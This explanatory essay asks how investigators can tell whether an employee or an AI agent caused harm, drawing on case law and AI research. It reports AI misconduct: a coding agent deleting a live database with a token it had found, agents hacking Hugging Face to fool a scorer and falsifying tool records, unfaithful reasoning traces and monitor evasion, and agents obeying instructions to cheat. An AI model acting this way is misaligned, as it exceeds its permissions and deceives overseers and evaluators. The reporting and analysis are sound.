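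Harm that benefits nobody also suggests an error. The developer had no obvious reason to want 48,218 of his own files deleted. But a saboteur may want only the damage, and someone getting rid of one incriminating document may delete many other files to hide it. Mistakes can also benefit somebody by accident. If an agent confuses two suppliers and pays £84,000 to the wrong one, that supplier's owner may happen to know the clerk.

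An instruction that forbids the harm, as when the developer told Claude Code to leave his originals alone, seems to be strong evidence of the employee's innocence, but it is weaker if the employee could have influenced the agent in another way. For example, a clerk who had planted a false account number in the agent's memory could safely add "and please check all bank details carefully" to the request, because the agent might check them against the false number.

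The same mistake may also appear in other people's sessions. If three other clerks' agents confused the same two suppliers that month, the company has good evidence of a fault it needs to fix and little reason to single out one clerk. The investigator should still check whether all four agents had read the same shared file, because someone, possibly one of the four clerks, may have put a false instruction in it.

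## How far can the agent's own account be trusted?

An agent can give two accounts of what it did. It writes a reasoning trace before it acts, and anyone who can still open the session can ask it for an explanation afterwards. The explanation is easier to get and usually reads better, but it is weaker evidence than the trace.

### The PocketOS confession

PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking, lost its live database in April 2026 to the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Landymore's *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database* relays founder Jer Crane's account. During a routine task, the agent found a login credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It used an access token it had come across, and Crane said that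 nobody at PocketOS knew this token could authorise anything at all on the account. A single call deleted the live database and the recent backups in nine seconds, and Railway's system did not ask for confirmation.

Customers lost reservations and new sign-ups, and Live Science reports that some could not find records for people arriving to collect their cars. PocketOS worked from a three-month-old backup until Railway restored the missing data.

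Crane asked the agent to explain itself. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, a separate copy for testing, and had not checked. It also wrote, "I ran a destructive action without being asked." In his post on X, Crane called the reply a written confession that listed the safety rules the agent had broken. A forum thread titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* reproduces part of the post.

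That sentence would help an employee accused of ordering the deletion, but it is the least important part of the reply. The session transcript should show whether anybody asked for a deletion, and Railway's records should show the call. The statement that the agent "guessed" is harder to check, since only something written before the call could support it. Landymore warns that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's diagnosis of itself and so is not wholly reliable.

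### Why a confession is weak evidence

When someone asks a model "why did you do that?", it generates a new answer from its context rather than retrieving a stored memory of its reasons. By then the context includes the request, the tool calls, the damage and the question, but in some products it no longer includes the reasoning that came before the act. In those products, the model infers a plausible motive from the log, much as a stranger would, and a different model given the same log might well write a similar confession.

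An agent that has read the log can give a correct and useful summary of which files it opened and in what order. What it writes about causes is less reliable, but one commenter in the forum thread went too far in writing that Crane might as well say his tarot deck had confessed.

An AI model can give a correct answer and then wrongly describe how it reached it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of steps estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined them to get 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which did not match the steps the researchers had traced. This was one sum on a model that is now old, but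 there is no obvious reason to expect a more accurate explanation from an agent that has paid an invoice.

The PocketOS confession also draws on what the company had written. Crane said he had given the agent explicit safety rules. The reply lists the principles the agent broke and quotes, in capitals, a command never to guess. When a model's context contains both a set of rules and a disaster, the model is very likely to produce a list of broken rules, whether or not the rules influenced its earlier actions.

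The wording of the question also affects the agent's answer. Suppose the clerk with the missing £84,000 asks the agent, "Why did you change the bank details when I never told you to?" The agent will probably apologise for acting without permission. If the employer asks, "Which of the clerk's instructions made you change the bank details?", it will probably name one. Each question suggests the answer the questioner wants. The order of the questions matters too, because the first answer stays in the context and influences the second. A clerk who questions the agent before the investigators do can leave an apology in the session for them to find.

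Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes a Texas lawsuit over a fatal explosion. An engineer whom the manufacturer 3M had hired as an expert witness had to hand over about 350 pages of his ChatGPT history, which included a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury put 30 per cent of the fault on 3M, though it may have had other reasons for doing so. Anyone who had seen that request would give little weight to ChatGPT's answer.

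Crane had an interest in the answer as well. He blamed "systemic failures" at two vendors and said he had contacted lawyers, and a text in which a vendor's product takes the blame is useful to a customer with a possible claim. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* points out that PocketOS was using the agent on live systems instead of in a test environment, which puts some of the fault on PocketOS. This doesn't show that Crane's account is wrong, but it is why an investigator needs the exact questions put to the agent, in order, along with its replies.

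Even then the confession may hardly move the odds. Suppose that agents challenged in the clerk's words reply that nobody asked them in 95 out of 100 innocent cases and in 80 out of 100 guilty ones. The likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 80, or about 1.2, which is almost nothing. (These figures are invented, but an investigator could estimate real ones by replay, asking the same question at the end of each run.)

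Even an accurate confession could mislead. If the clerk had planted the false account number in the agent's memory, the agent could correctly say that the clerk had not asked it to change anything.

### Does the reasoning trace reflect the cause?

A trace has a clear advantage over a confession because the model wrote it before the harm, when nobody had accused anyone and no questioner was looking for a particular answer. The model also uses the trace as it works, since each new word depends partly on the words before it. But a trace can leave out something that influenced the act, and researchers have tested for this by planting the influence themselves.

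In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions and asked them to reason step by step before answering. In one version, the worked examples before each question all had (A) as the correct answer. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. These nudges cut accuracy by as much as 36 per cent across 13 kinds of task. The researchers then read 426 explanations that supported the answer the models had been nudged towards. Only one mentioned the nudge, and the rest gave ordinary-looking arguments for the wrong answer.

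Those models had no special training in reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested two that did. They asked each question with and without a hint at the answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. It did in 25 per cent of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek's R1. For hints stating that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1.

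All of these models are several generations old, so investigators should not use the percentages in a calculation about the clerk's agent. The tasks were also exam questions that a model could answer without much reasoning. Changing a supplier's bank details takes several steps, and the agent has to get the new number from somewhere, so it has more reason to write down the source. But a note in the agent's memory works much like the hints in these experiments, and a trace that doesn't mention the note does not show that the note had no effect.

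The latest evidence suggests that omissions may be getting more common. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its system card reported "a substantial decrease" in how well the model's traces can be monitored, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The measure concerns how far the trace contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour, according to a passage of the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. Astra scored significantly below GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. The decrease appeared in OpenAI's standard tests, and OpenAI also found that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly when instructed to.

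Given this finding, if Astra had paid the £84,000 and its trace contained nothing odd, an investigator could conclude less from that than if the trace were Sol's. With either model, a trace that names the invoice as the source of the new account number is still a useful lead. Astra also overstepped less often than Sol in OpenAI's tests, so a company that moves to it may have fewer incidents to explain but less evidence in the traces to explain them.

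Later models could be even harder to read. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that lets the model pass its internal results through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. Several safety experts told the magazine that their main worry was that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read the reasoning steps at all. They were less worried about Astra's own reasoning.

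### What METR learned from traces

The best argument for reading traces comes from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems during a test. OpenAI let in three outside researchers, two from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, working under contract with METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what they found in six days on OpenAI's premises. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on a message board they had created, which is more evidence than most employers could expect to have.

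In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to break into software through one particular flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. Some of the tasks were impossible. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flags, yet about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. An investigator who saw only these actions would probably have concluded that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

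METR inferred a different motive. The agents believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped that records of other test runs at Hugging Face would show them how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. Investigators would probably not have discovered a mistaken belief like this from a list of commands.

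Evidence beyond the agents' reasoning also supported the inference. Messages on the board discussed the same problem, and one agent that coordinated much of the work devoted most of its tasks to ways of making a cheat look legitimate. In their reasoning, agents wrote surprisingly openly about deceiving the scorer and showed little interest in disguising those passages, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read them.

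METR wrote that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scorer, and described its answers to the questions it had agreed with OpenAI as preliminary. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. These agents missed a large amount of data in one early analysis and invented differences between two sets of transcripts in another. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change with a harmless description, and the agent reviewing the incident did not make clear that this was deceptive.

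METR did not notice the agents it used to read the transcripts lying, but it could not rule this out. It also could not query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained tool-call records that the agents had falsified in small tests. METR said it was less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. According to Defense One (2026), investigator Ajeya Cotra wrote that they had "only scratched the surface" of what the agents did and why.

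The clerk's case is simpler in one respect, because a person could read the whole session in an afternoon. But METR could compare hundreds of agents, while the clerk's employer has only one trace. METR was also explaining why agents had gone beyond instructions it could read, whereas the employer's record may be missing an instruction.

### Testimony or machine output

An agent's confession reads like witness testimony but lacks the safeguards of an oath and cross-examination by the other side. Someone can question the model, as Crane did, but its answers come from the same process as the confession and have the same faults.

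American federal courts would probably treat the agent's account as machine output. The hearsay rule keeps out many statements made outside court because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made them. Judge Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that the rule is likely not to apply to AI output, since nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The result would be slightly perverse, because a colleague's remark that "the clerk never asked for that" might be inadmissible even where the same words from the agent are admissible. The clerk's own messages in the transcript are a person's statements, so the ordinary rules apply to them.

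The party that offers the text must also authenticate it by showing that it is what the party claims. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a reasonable finding that the item is genuine, and Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify a record generated by an electronic process. A certificate could establish that the words came from the clerk's session on a certain date, but not that the agent's explanation is true. The committee's notes treat these as separate questions, although Rule 901(b)(9) blurs the distinction by referring to whether a system "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reports that a committee memo criticised this wording but warned that abolishing the provision could cause trouble for simpler machine evidence.

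The proposed Rule 707 would set a reliability test for AI output that a party offers without an expert, if the same statement from a human witness would count as expert opinion. The party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Under the committee's May 2026 revision, this would ordinarily require an expert who can explain how the system produced the output. If nobody can explain it, courts should exclude the output in most cases under the draft note, unless evidence such as a validation study shows a low error rate.

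An agent's statement about why it deleted a database looks like an opinion on the cause of a software failure, which an expert would normally give. If Rule 707 applied, a court would probably exclude a confession like the one at PocketOS, because nobody has shown that such explanations are usually right. The log of tool calls is closer to an ordinary computer record. The rule would therefore cover some parts of a transcript but not others, and it isn't obvious whether it would cover a reasoning trace. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that speakers at the committee's expert panels on 15 October 2026 struggled to separate "AI-generated" evidence from ordinary uses of software.

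Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 may never take effect. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish a first version, with the Department of Justice opposed, and took public comments until February 2026. In June 2026 the rule went back for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already reported that the rule was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project on AI evidence. Ontario, by contrast, is moving toward adopting rules. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that the province expected the text of its draft civil rules in November.

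Some critics think Rule 707 would solve a problem that has yet to appear. One witness, whose statement is in a hearing packet from U.S. Courts (2026), searched the case law up to January 2026 and found no attempt to offer a generative model's conclusions without an expert. Another criticism is that the rule would encourage such evidence. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes the law professor Andrea Roth, who replied that the existing rules already allow it.

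The rule could help or hurt the clerk. It would make it harder for an employer to show a jury a damaging reply from the agent. But it would also make an innocent clerk pay for an expert before a jury could hear a helpful reply. Commenters on the proposal raised this concern about parties with little money.

Most such disputes will probably never reach a jury, and an employer's disciplinary panel does not have to follow rules of evidence. In Britain, a tribunal reviewing a dismissal for misconduct applies the test from *British Home Stores v Burchell* (1978), which asks whether the employer genuinely believed the employee was guilty, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable investigation. The panel may consider the agent's confession under that test, but a dismissal based on the confession alone would be hard to defend as reasonable. Clearing an employee on the confession alone is the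 same mistake, though a tribunal is unlikely to review that decision.

### What a trace needs beside it

Suppose the trace just before the change of bank details reads, "The user wants this supplier's payments to go to the new account." The investigator should first look for the message it refers to. If the clerk's chat contains an order to change the account, that order is the evidence and the trace adds little. If it doesn't, the model may have attributed a line from an invoice or a shared file to the user, much as the agents in the earlier poisoned-memory experiment cited a planted document as company policy. That line in the trace should not count against the clerk until somebody finds its source and connects the clerk to it.

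Now suppose the trace reads, "These two supplier names match, so the number on this invoice must be a correction." This favours the clerk, and its claims can be checked against records outside the model. If the new bank account number does belong to a supplier with a similar name, and a replay sometimes produces the same confusion, the trace deserves real weight. If the bank account belongs to a stranger, the trace is wrong about something important, and the clerk can't rely on it.

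The investigator should copy the trace before anyone questions the agent, preferably from a record that the clerk and the clerk's manager cannot edit. If the company has only the vendor's summary of the reasoning, a missing detail means even less, because the summary may have dropped it. When a later explanation contradicts the trace, the trace is usually more reliable. A company that uses one line of a trace against the clerk should give the clerk the whole session, because the text that prompted the line may be several pages earlier.

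## What shows that the employee meant the harm?

If investigators establish that the clerk typed the false account number into the agent's memory the day before the payment, they still have to find out whether the clerk knew it was false. An honest clerk could have copied it from a fraudster's letter. Courts have already had to decide what people intended when they did harm through software that ran unattended.

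### What a prosecutor has to prove

The main American law on computer sabotage is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction for section 1030(a)(5)(A), *Intentional Damage to a Protected Computer*, a prosecutor must prove that the defendant knowingly caused the transmission of a program, code, command or information to a computer and intended the resulting damage. An employee who asks an agent to tidy a folder has knowingly caused some commands to be sent. If the agent then deletes the company's backups, the employee is guilty of this offense only if the employee intended the deletion.

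Having broad permissions on a system is not a defence to sabotage. Michael Thomas managed IT operations at ClickMotive, a software and web-hosting company. Upset that the company had fired his friend, he spent a weekend deleting 625 backup files, forwarding executives' emails to himself and changing a setting so that remote access would fail at the next restart. He argued on appeal that he had full access to the system and that his job included deleting files. In *United States of America v. Michael Thomas*, Judge Costa (2017) rejected this argument because, under the law, he needed permission for each particular act of damage.

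The same judgment explains why carelessness isn't enough. The Act also punishes reckless damage, and some damage that nobody intended, but only if the person wasn't authorized to access the computer. Employees who are authorized to use it are liable only for damage they meant to cause. A clerk who turned off the approval step to get home early might well be fired, but would not have committed this offence even if the agent had wiped the accounts. The difference between carelessness and giving a direction can matter a great deal, because the offence carried a maximum of ten years in prison in a recent case.

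The missing £84,000 looks more like fraud than damage. The Act's separate fraud offence requires "intent to defraud", according to the text on GovInfo. The false bank details might also count as damage, because the Act's definition includes impairing the integrity of data. A prosecutor would have to prove intent for either offence.

### Acting through an instrument

An employee who used an agent never personally entered the payment or pressed the delete key. This makes little difference in American law. Section 2(b) of the federal criminal code, printed in the U.S. Code's *Principals* (2011), punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they or another person had performed it directly. A note to the section explains that this includes working through an "innocent agent or instrumentality", even when the person deliberately avoided doing the act themselves. (The "agent"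 in the note is a human go-between.)

Section 2(b) requires only one guilty party, unlike the ordinary rule on accomplices, so a prosecutor shouldn't need to show that a language model can be guilty of anything. The section can also apply to someone who had no power to perform the act. In the Second Circuit's *United States of America v. Alan Heyman* (1986), an account executive at Merrill Lynch had no duty to file reports on currency transactions, which was the job of the cashier's department. The court held that he could still be criminally liable through section 2(b). By similar reasoning, a clerk without authority to release payments could be liable for getting an AI agent to release one, but the prosecutor would still have to prove that the clerk did so wilfully.

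Some employees will say they didn't know what the agent would do. If they took care not to find out, a court may treat them as if they had known, under a doctrine called wilful blindness. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a patent case, the person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate action to avoid learning of it. The Court said this requires more than recklessness or negligence.

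A clerk who thought an invoice was probably forged, and turned off the approval screen to avoid seeing the account number, would meet both requirements, but one who had turned it off months earlier because it was annoying would meet neither. The settings file would look the same in both cases, so investigators need to know when the clerk changed the setting and what the clerk had seen by then. Wilful blindness substitutes for knowledge, which is not quite the same as intending to cause damage, so it is likely to be more useful in fraud cases than in sabotage cases.

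### The trader who blamed his program

Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, used software that traded far faster than a person could. A jury convicted him of fraud and of spoofing, which means placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone can accept it. Judge Ripple upheld the convictions in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017) and described how the scheme worked.

In one round of copper trading, the software offered five contracts at slightly above the market price. It then placed large orders to buy, which made demand appear to be rising, and the five contracts sold. Next it placed large orders to sell a total of 184 contracts, which pushed the price down, and it bought five contracts back at a lower price. It then cancelled the large orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second. Over about ten weeks in 2011, the software did this tens of thousands of times and made Coscia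 $1.4 million.

The cancellations alone were weak evidence, because Coscia could point out that high-speed traders cancel 98 per cent of their orders. But Jeremiah Park, who wrote the software, testified for the prosecution that Coscia had asked for programs that would act "like a decoy". The programs cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, as soon as another trader accepted part of one, or once the small order had gone through. Coscia had not put similar limits on the small orders. When a regulator asked him why, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed." At his trial he said the limits reduced his risk and he had thought this was common sense.

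The trading record made that hard to believe. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled 35.61 per cent of his small orders and 0.08 per cent of his large ones. Fewer than 1 per cent of his large orders stayed on the market for more than a second, compared with 65 per cent of those from other high-speed traders. Ripple accepted that no single piece of evidence necessarily proved spoofing, but held that a jury could easily find intent from the evidence as a whole. Coscia received a three-year sentence. In August 2025, the same court again treated spoofing as fraud in a case against three former JPMorgan traders (Quinn Emanuel, *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*).

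Coscia did not have to decide on each cancellation as it happened, because his intention was already clear from what he had asked Park to build and from the rules in the programs. By the same reasoning, a clerk who plants a false account number on Monday can be guilty of the payment that the agent makes on Tuesday. The clerk's requests and standing instructions to the agent are the closest equivalent to what Coscia told Park, and a transcript may preserve them more exactly than Park remembered Coscia's.

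The comparison is less helpful to a prosecutor in other ways. Coscia's programs followed fixed rules and did what he had paid for, whereas an agent chooses many of its own steps and can choose badly. His programs also repeated the scheme too often for it to be an accident, but the clerk's agent made only one wrong payment. Investigators could still use the method from his case and compare the clerk's instructions for this payment with the usual ones. If the clerk normally asks the agent to telephone suppliers about new bank details and left that out only for this supplier, the omission needs an explanation.

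### The developer's kill switch

Davis Lu worked as a software developer for a company in Ohio. According to the Justice Department's *Texas Man Convicted of Sabotaging his Employer's Computer Systems and Deleting Data*, he began to sabotage the company's systems after a 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and access. Some of his code crashed servers. He also wrote a "kill switch" that would lock out every user if the company disabled his account. It went off on 9 September 2019 and affected thousands of people around the world.

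That press release says the company had just dismissed him, while the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* says the company had put him on leave and asked for his laptop. The second version fits better, since both releases say he worked there until October.

Lu had named the kill switch IsDLEnabledinAD, short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory" (the company's list of user accounts). He named other code after the Japanese word for destruction. He had searched the internet for ways to hide running processes and delete files quickly. On the day he had to hand in his laptop, he deleted encrypted data and ran a command to stop forensic software from recovering it, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*. A jury convicted him in March 2025, and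 he received a four-year sentence that August.

Most of this evidence has an innocent explanation when taken on its own. Developers look up how to delete files quickly, and people wipe private data from a work laptop before returning it. Many employees lose responsibilities and do no harm. Closing someone's account can even break a system by accident, if a program was running under that person's login. But it is hard to think of an honest reason to write code that checks whether one named developer still has an account and locks out the whole company if he doesn't.

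A case like Lu's would be harder to prove if an AI agent had written the code. An agent asked to "make sure the login system depends on my account" might choose the kill switch's name and locking mechanism itself, so a damning name would show less about the employee's intent. The request would still be strong evidence. But if the employee had asked only for a routine to check which accounts were active, the kill switch could be the agent's own bad design.

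### What the employee did beforehand

The order of an employee's requests can reveal more than the wording of any one of them. Suppose that on Monday the clerk asks the agent whether it compares new bank details with older invoices, and the agent replies that it does so only when its memory contains no note about the supplier. The clerk writes such a note that evening and, on Tuesday, asks the agent to clear the invoices. Together these messages look like a plan, although each is harmless by itself. But a conscientious clerk might have asked the same question, then written the note because a letter about new bank details had arrived that afternoon. The letter, or a record of its arrival, would support the innocent explanation.

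Changes that make the harm harder to notice or undo are also evidence that the employee meant it. Thomas entered false contact details in the system that alerted staff to faults, so the alerts would not reach them. He also destroyed the virtual machine that made backups for one server and did not start its replacement. One of these acts alone might have looked like clumsy maintenance, but together they prevented ClickMotive from noticing a failure or recovering from it. The clerk's equivalent would be switching off the email that tells a supplier about a change of bank details. The clerk might have done that because suppliers complained about too many emails, but then the complaints should be on file.

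Whether a change to the agent's permissions suggests intent depends largely on the employee's habits. If an employee gives the agent full access every Friday to save time, doing so on the Friday when the data disappeared is not unusual. It is more suspicious if the employee gave full access for the first time that day and restored the limits an hour later. Even then, the task may have needed the access, and the employee may have removed it afterwards out of caution.

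People may rehearse more often when they use an agent to do damage than when they do it themselves. Somebody who deletes a folder by hand knows that the command will work, but somebody who hopes that an agent will delete it in response to a vague request can't be sure, so they have reason to try the wording on a copy first. Honest users also test agents on copies, and companies should want them to. The difference is what they do with the result. If the agent deletes the copy and the employee then adds a warning to the request, this counts in the employee's favour. If the employee instead uses the same wording on the real folder, it is very hard to believe that the deletion was a surprise.

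Experts at Thomas's trial testified that his actions did not fit a normal malfunction, ordinary troubleshooting or a novice's mistakes. Such testimony is weaker when an agent carried out the commands, because agents make mistakes that even a novice would be unlikely to make, such as wiping a live database to fix a login problem. An expert who rules out human error therefore also has to say whether an agent would do the same thing by accident.

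### What a click on "approve" proves

Many agents ask the user to approve a risky step before taking it. A recorded click proves only that somebody using the clerk's session accepted whatever was on the screen, so it isn't enough to refute the clerk's claim that the agent acted alone.

If the screen showed only "Update supplier record?", the clerk may have had no idea that the update included a new account number. If it showed the old and new numbers side by side, the clerk might still not have looked at them. Even a clerk who compared them could have believed that the supplier had changed banks. A click can therefore be good evidence that the clerk allowed the change but very poor evidence that the clerk knew it was fraudulent.

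People who approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them. An investigator can use a clerk's earlier approvals to estimate how much this weakens an approval as evidence of guilt. Suppose, using invented figures, that a guilty clerk would always approve the false change, and that this clerk approves 98 per cent of all such requests anyway. The likelihood ratio is 100 divided by 98, or about 1.02, so the approval is almost no evidence of guilt. If the clerk normally approves only 40 per cent of changes to bank details and queries the rest, the ratio is 2.5, which is still modest but makes the approval worth asking about. The 40 per cent would have to come from changes that looked about as suspicious as this one.

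The timing of the click may help too. A clerk who approved 30 changes in 40 seconds did not read them all, while one who rejected two changes, opened the third and accepted it after half a minute had probably read the third. But the company wanted clerks to read carefully, and an honest clerk who had received a convincing letter would have done the same. Treating careful reading as a sign of guilt and quick approval as a sign of innocence would be a mistake, because staff would soon learn not to read.

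Approving by habit is not wilful blindness either, unless the clerk suspected something was wrong and avoided looking. It may be negligent, in which case the company should also ask why it designed a control that required so many clicks.

An employee is less likely to have approved an action by mistake if the screen described it clearly. If the request read "Permanently delete the live customer database and all backups", an employee who approved it would struggle to explain the click as routine. A signed approval that includes the exact action and account number would also be better evidence of what the employee was shown.

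### What the employee did afterwards

A person who did not expect the harm usually has to discover it, so investigators should look for signs that the employee knew about it too early. If the clerk searched for "how long does a bank take to reverse a payment" two hours after the £84,000 left and weeks before the supplier rang, the clerk may have known that something was wrong. The same search on the day of the supplier's call would be an ordinary reaction.

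Thomas also gave himself away. Before the FBI contacted him, he told his dismissed friend that he might have broken the law, and he named the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to the legal blog 600 Camp. He later told the FBI that he had been frustrated and had wanted to make his successor's job harder. Two days before a grand jury met to consider charges, he left for Brazil. His leaving is much weaker evidence than what he told the FBI, because a frightened innocent person might also flee.

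An employee's calmness or distress is weak evidence of whether they meant the harm, and so is how quickly they report the loss. A guilty employee may report it at once to be the first to blame the agent, and an innocent one may delay for fear of dismissal.

Deleted records can be strong evidence if the employee chose what to delete. Someone who deletes one conversation from the afternoon of the payment and keeps the rest of the year's probably knew what it contained. A general clear-out is weaker evidence, particularly if the employee does one every month. Investigators also have to rule out deletion by the software, since some agents delete their own logs on a schedule and an agent with access to the disk can delete a log by mistake.

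Lu and Thomas both had a grievance, but most people with a grievance don't commit sabotage. Whether the employee gained is usually more informative, especially if the money reached an account they control. Even then, the investigator should check whether the employee knew about the account before the payment, because a fraudster could send the employee a small share of the money to frame them.

Ripple rightly weighs all the evidence together, but an investigator who combines it by likelihood ratio must not count the same fact several times. If a company tells an employee that they are about to lose their job, that news may explain their angry messages, their searches about employment law and their deletion of private files. All three would then result from one event, and an innocent person could easily do all of them.

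### Conversations with a chatbot

People ask chatbots questions they might not ask a colleague, and prosecutors have begun to use these conversations as evidence. In December 2025, two brothers, Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, faced charges in the United States over the deletion of about 96 databases of government information shortly after a contractor dismissed them. Prosecutors alleged that about a minute after one deletion, Muneeb Akhter asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. The timing makes an innocent reason for the question, such as a full disk, much less likely. The AI tool gave advice but did not carry out the deletion, so nobody had to separate its choices from his.

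The meaning of the conversations is less clear in a case from New South Wales. Information Age reports that Christopher Duff pleaded not guilty to four charges over almost 9,000 sensitive documents from an online court registry. Prosecutors say that he used ChatGPT to write programs that downloaded the documents in bulk. They want to use his ChatGPT conversations as evidence, and told the judge that no Australian court had yet considered generative AI as proof of motive. They also allege that he asked for "coaching" on what to tell the police.

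Duff's lawyer said that his client had asked ChatGPT whether what was done was unauthorised or a crime. The lawyer suggested that the prosecution had to prove that Duff knew he had no authority, and that recklessness would not be enough. The question could support either side, because it suggests that Duff had doubts but wasn't certain. ChatGPT's reply, and whether Duff downloaded anything afterwards, should matter more. If ChatGPT plainly told him to stop and he carried on, he would find it hard to deny that he knew. If he asked only after he had finished, the question is weak evidence of what he knew earlier. The court adjourned the case for two weeks, with the evidence estimated at 10,000 pages or more.

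Courts may let prosecutors use an accused employee's conversations with an AI, even if the employee assumed they were private. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February 2026 that prosecutors could use about 31 documents that Bradley Heppner, a former financial executive, had created with Claude, according to PYMNTS's *Federal Judge Rules AI Chatbot Conversations Can Be Seized as Evidence* (2026). Heppner had used Claude to assess his legal position while the government was investigating him for fraud, and had included facts he had learned from his lawyer.

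Rakoff held that lawyer-client privilege did not apply because Claude is not a lawyer and the consumer service did not keep the conversations confidential. The protection for material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit did not apply either, because Heppner had acted on his own. The government accepted that the answer might have been different if a lawyer had directed the work.

The ruling covers whether prosecutors may read such conversations, not whether the conversations prove guilt. An innocent clerk who has just been accused of stealing £84,000 might well ask a chatbot what sentence the theft would carry, even though the question would look terrible in a disciplinary hearing. Conversations from before the payment deserve much more weight. If the clerk used the company's own AI agent for legal questions, the employer may be able to read those conversations without going to court.

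### The employee who only hints

It is easier to show that the employee meant the harm when they wrote something that reveals a purpose. But an employee can give the agent a goal and leave it to find the dishonest method, without ever mentioning the method. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested how people use that freedom in 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants (*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, *Nature*, 2025).

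In the basic task, people rolled a die ten times in private and reported the results. They earned one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on up to six cents, so anyone could earn more by lying. In the first study, 597 people either reported for themselves or had a machine report for them. There were three ways to instruct the machine:

- Some people wrote a rule for each roll, such as "if I roll a 2, report a 6".
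- Others chose one of three sets of example reports for the machine to learn from. One was honest, one always reported a 6 and one cheated occasionally.
- The rest turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

In a second study of 801 people, those in the machine groups could choose whether to use the machine, and about half used it. The results were nearly the same in both studies.

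| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| By writing rules | About 75% |
| By choosing examples | About 50% |
| By setting a goal | 12 to 16% |

Köbis and colleagues think that the vaguer methods make cheating feel less wrong, since people can get a dishonest result without spelling it out, even to themselves. The results fit this explanation well. If they are right, intent is harder to judge, because some of the people who turned the dial may never have formed a clear plan to cheat.

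The researchers then let people give instructions in ordinary language, as they would to a workplace agent. In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both human and machine agents. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. That is close to the rate among people who wrote rules and far below the rate among those who used the dial. People did not ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from humans. A fourth study used a mock tax return, with the tax going to the Red Cross. People asked for slightly more cheating from machines, telling them to declare an average of 82.9 per cent of income, compared with 85.0 per cent for human agents.

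The experiments do not support a general suspicion that people will ask an AI agent for things they would never ask of a colleague. The larger difference was in how often the agents obeyed. When told to cheat fully, human agents did so only about 25 to 40 per cent of the time, even though refusing cost them money. AI agents did so about 95 per cent of the time in the die task and 60 per cent in the tax task.

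A dishonest employee who hints at what they want from a colleague risks a refusal, and the colleague may later become a witness. An AI agent is less likely to refuse, although Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence.

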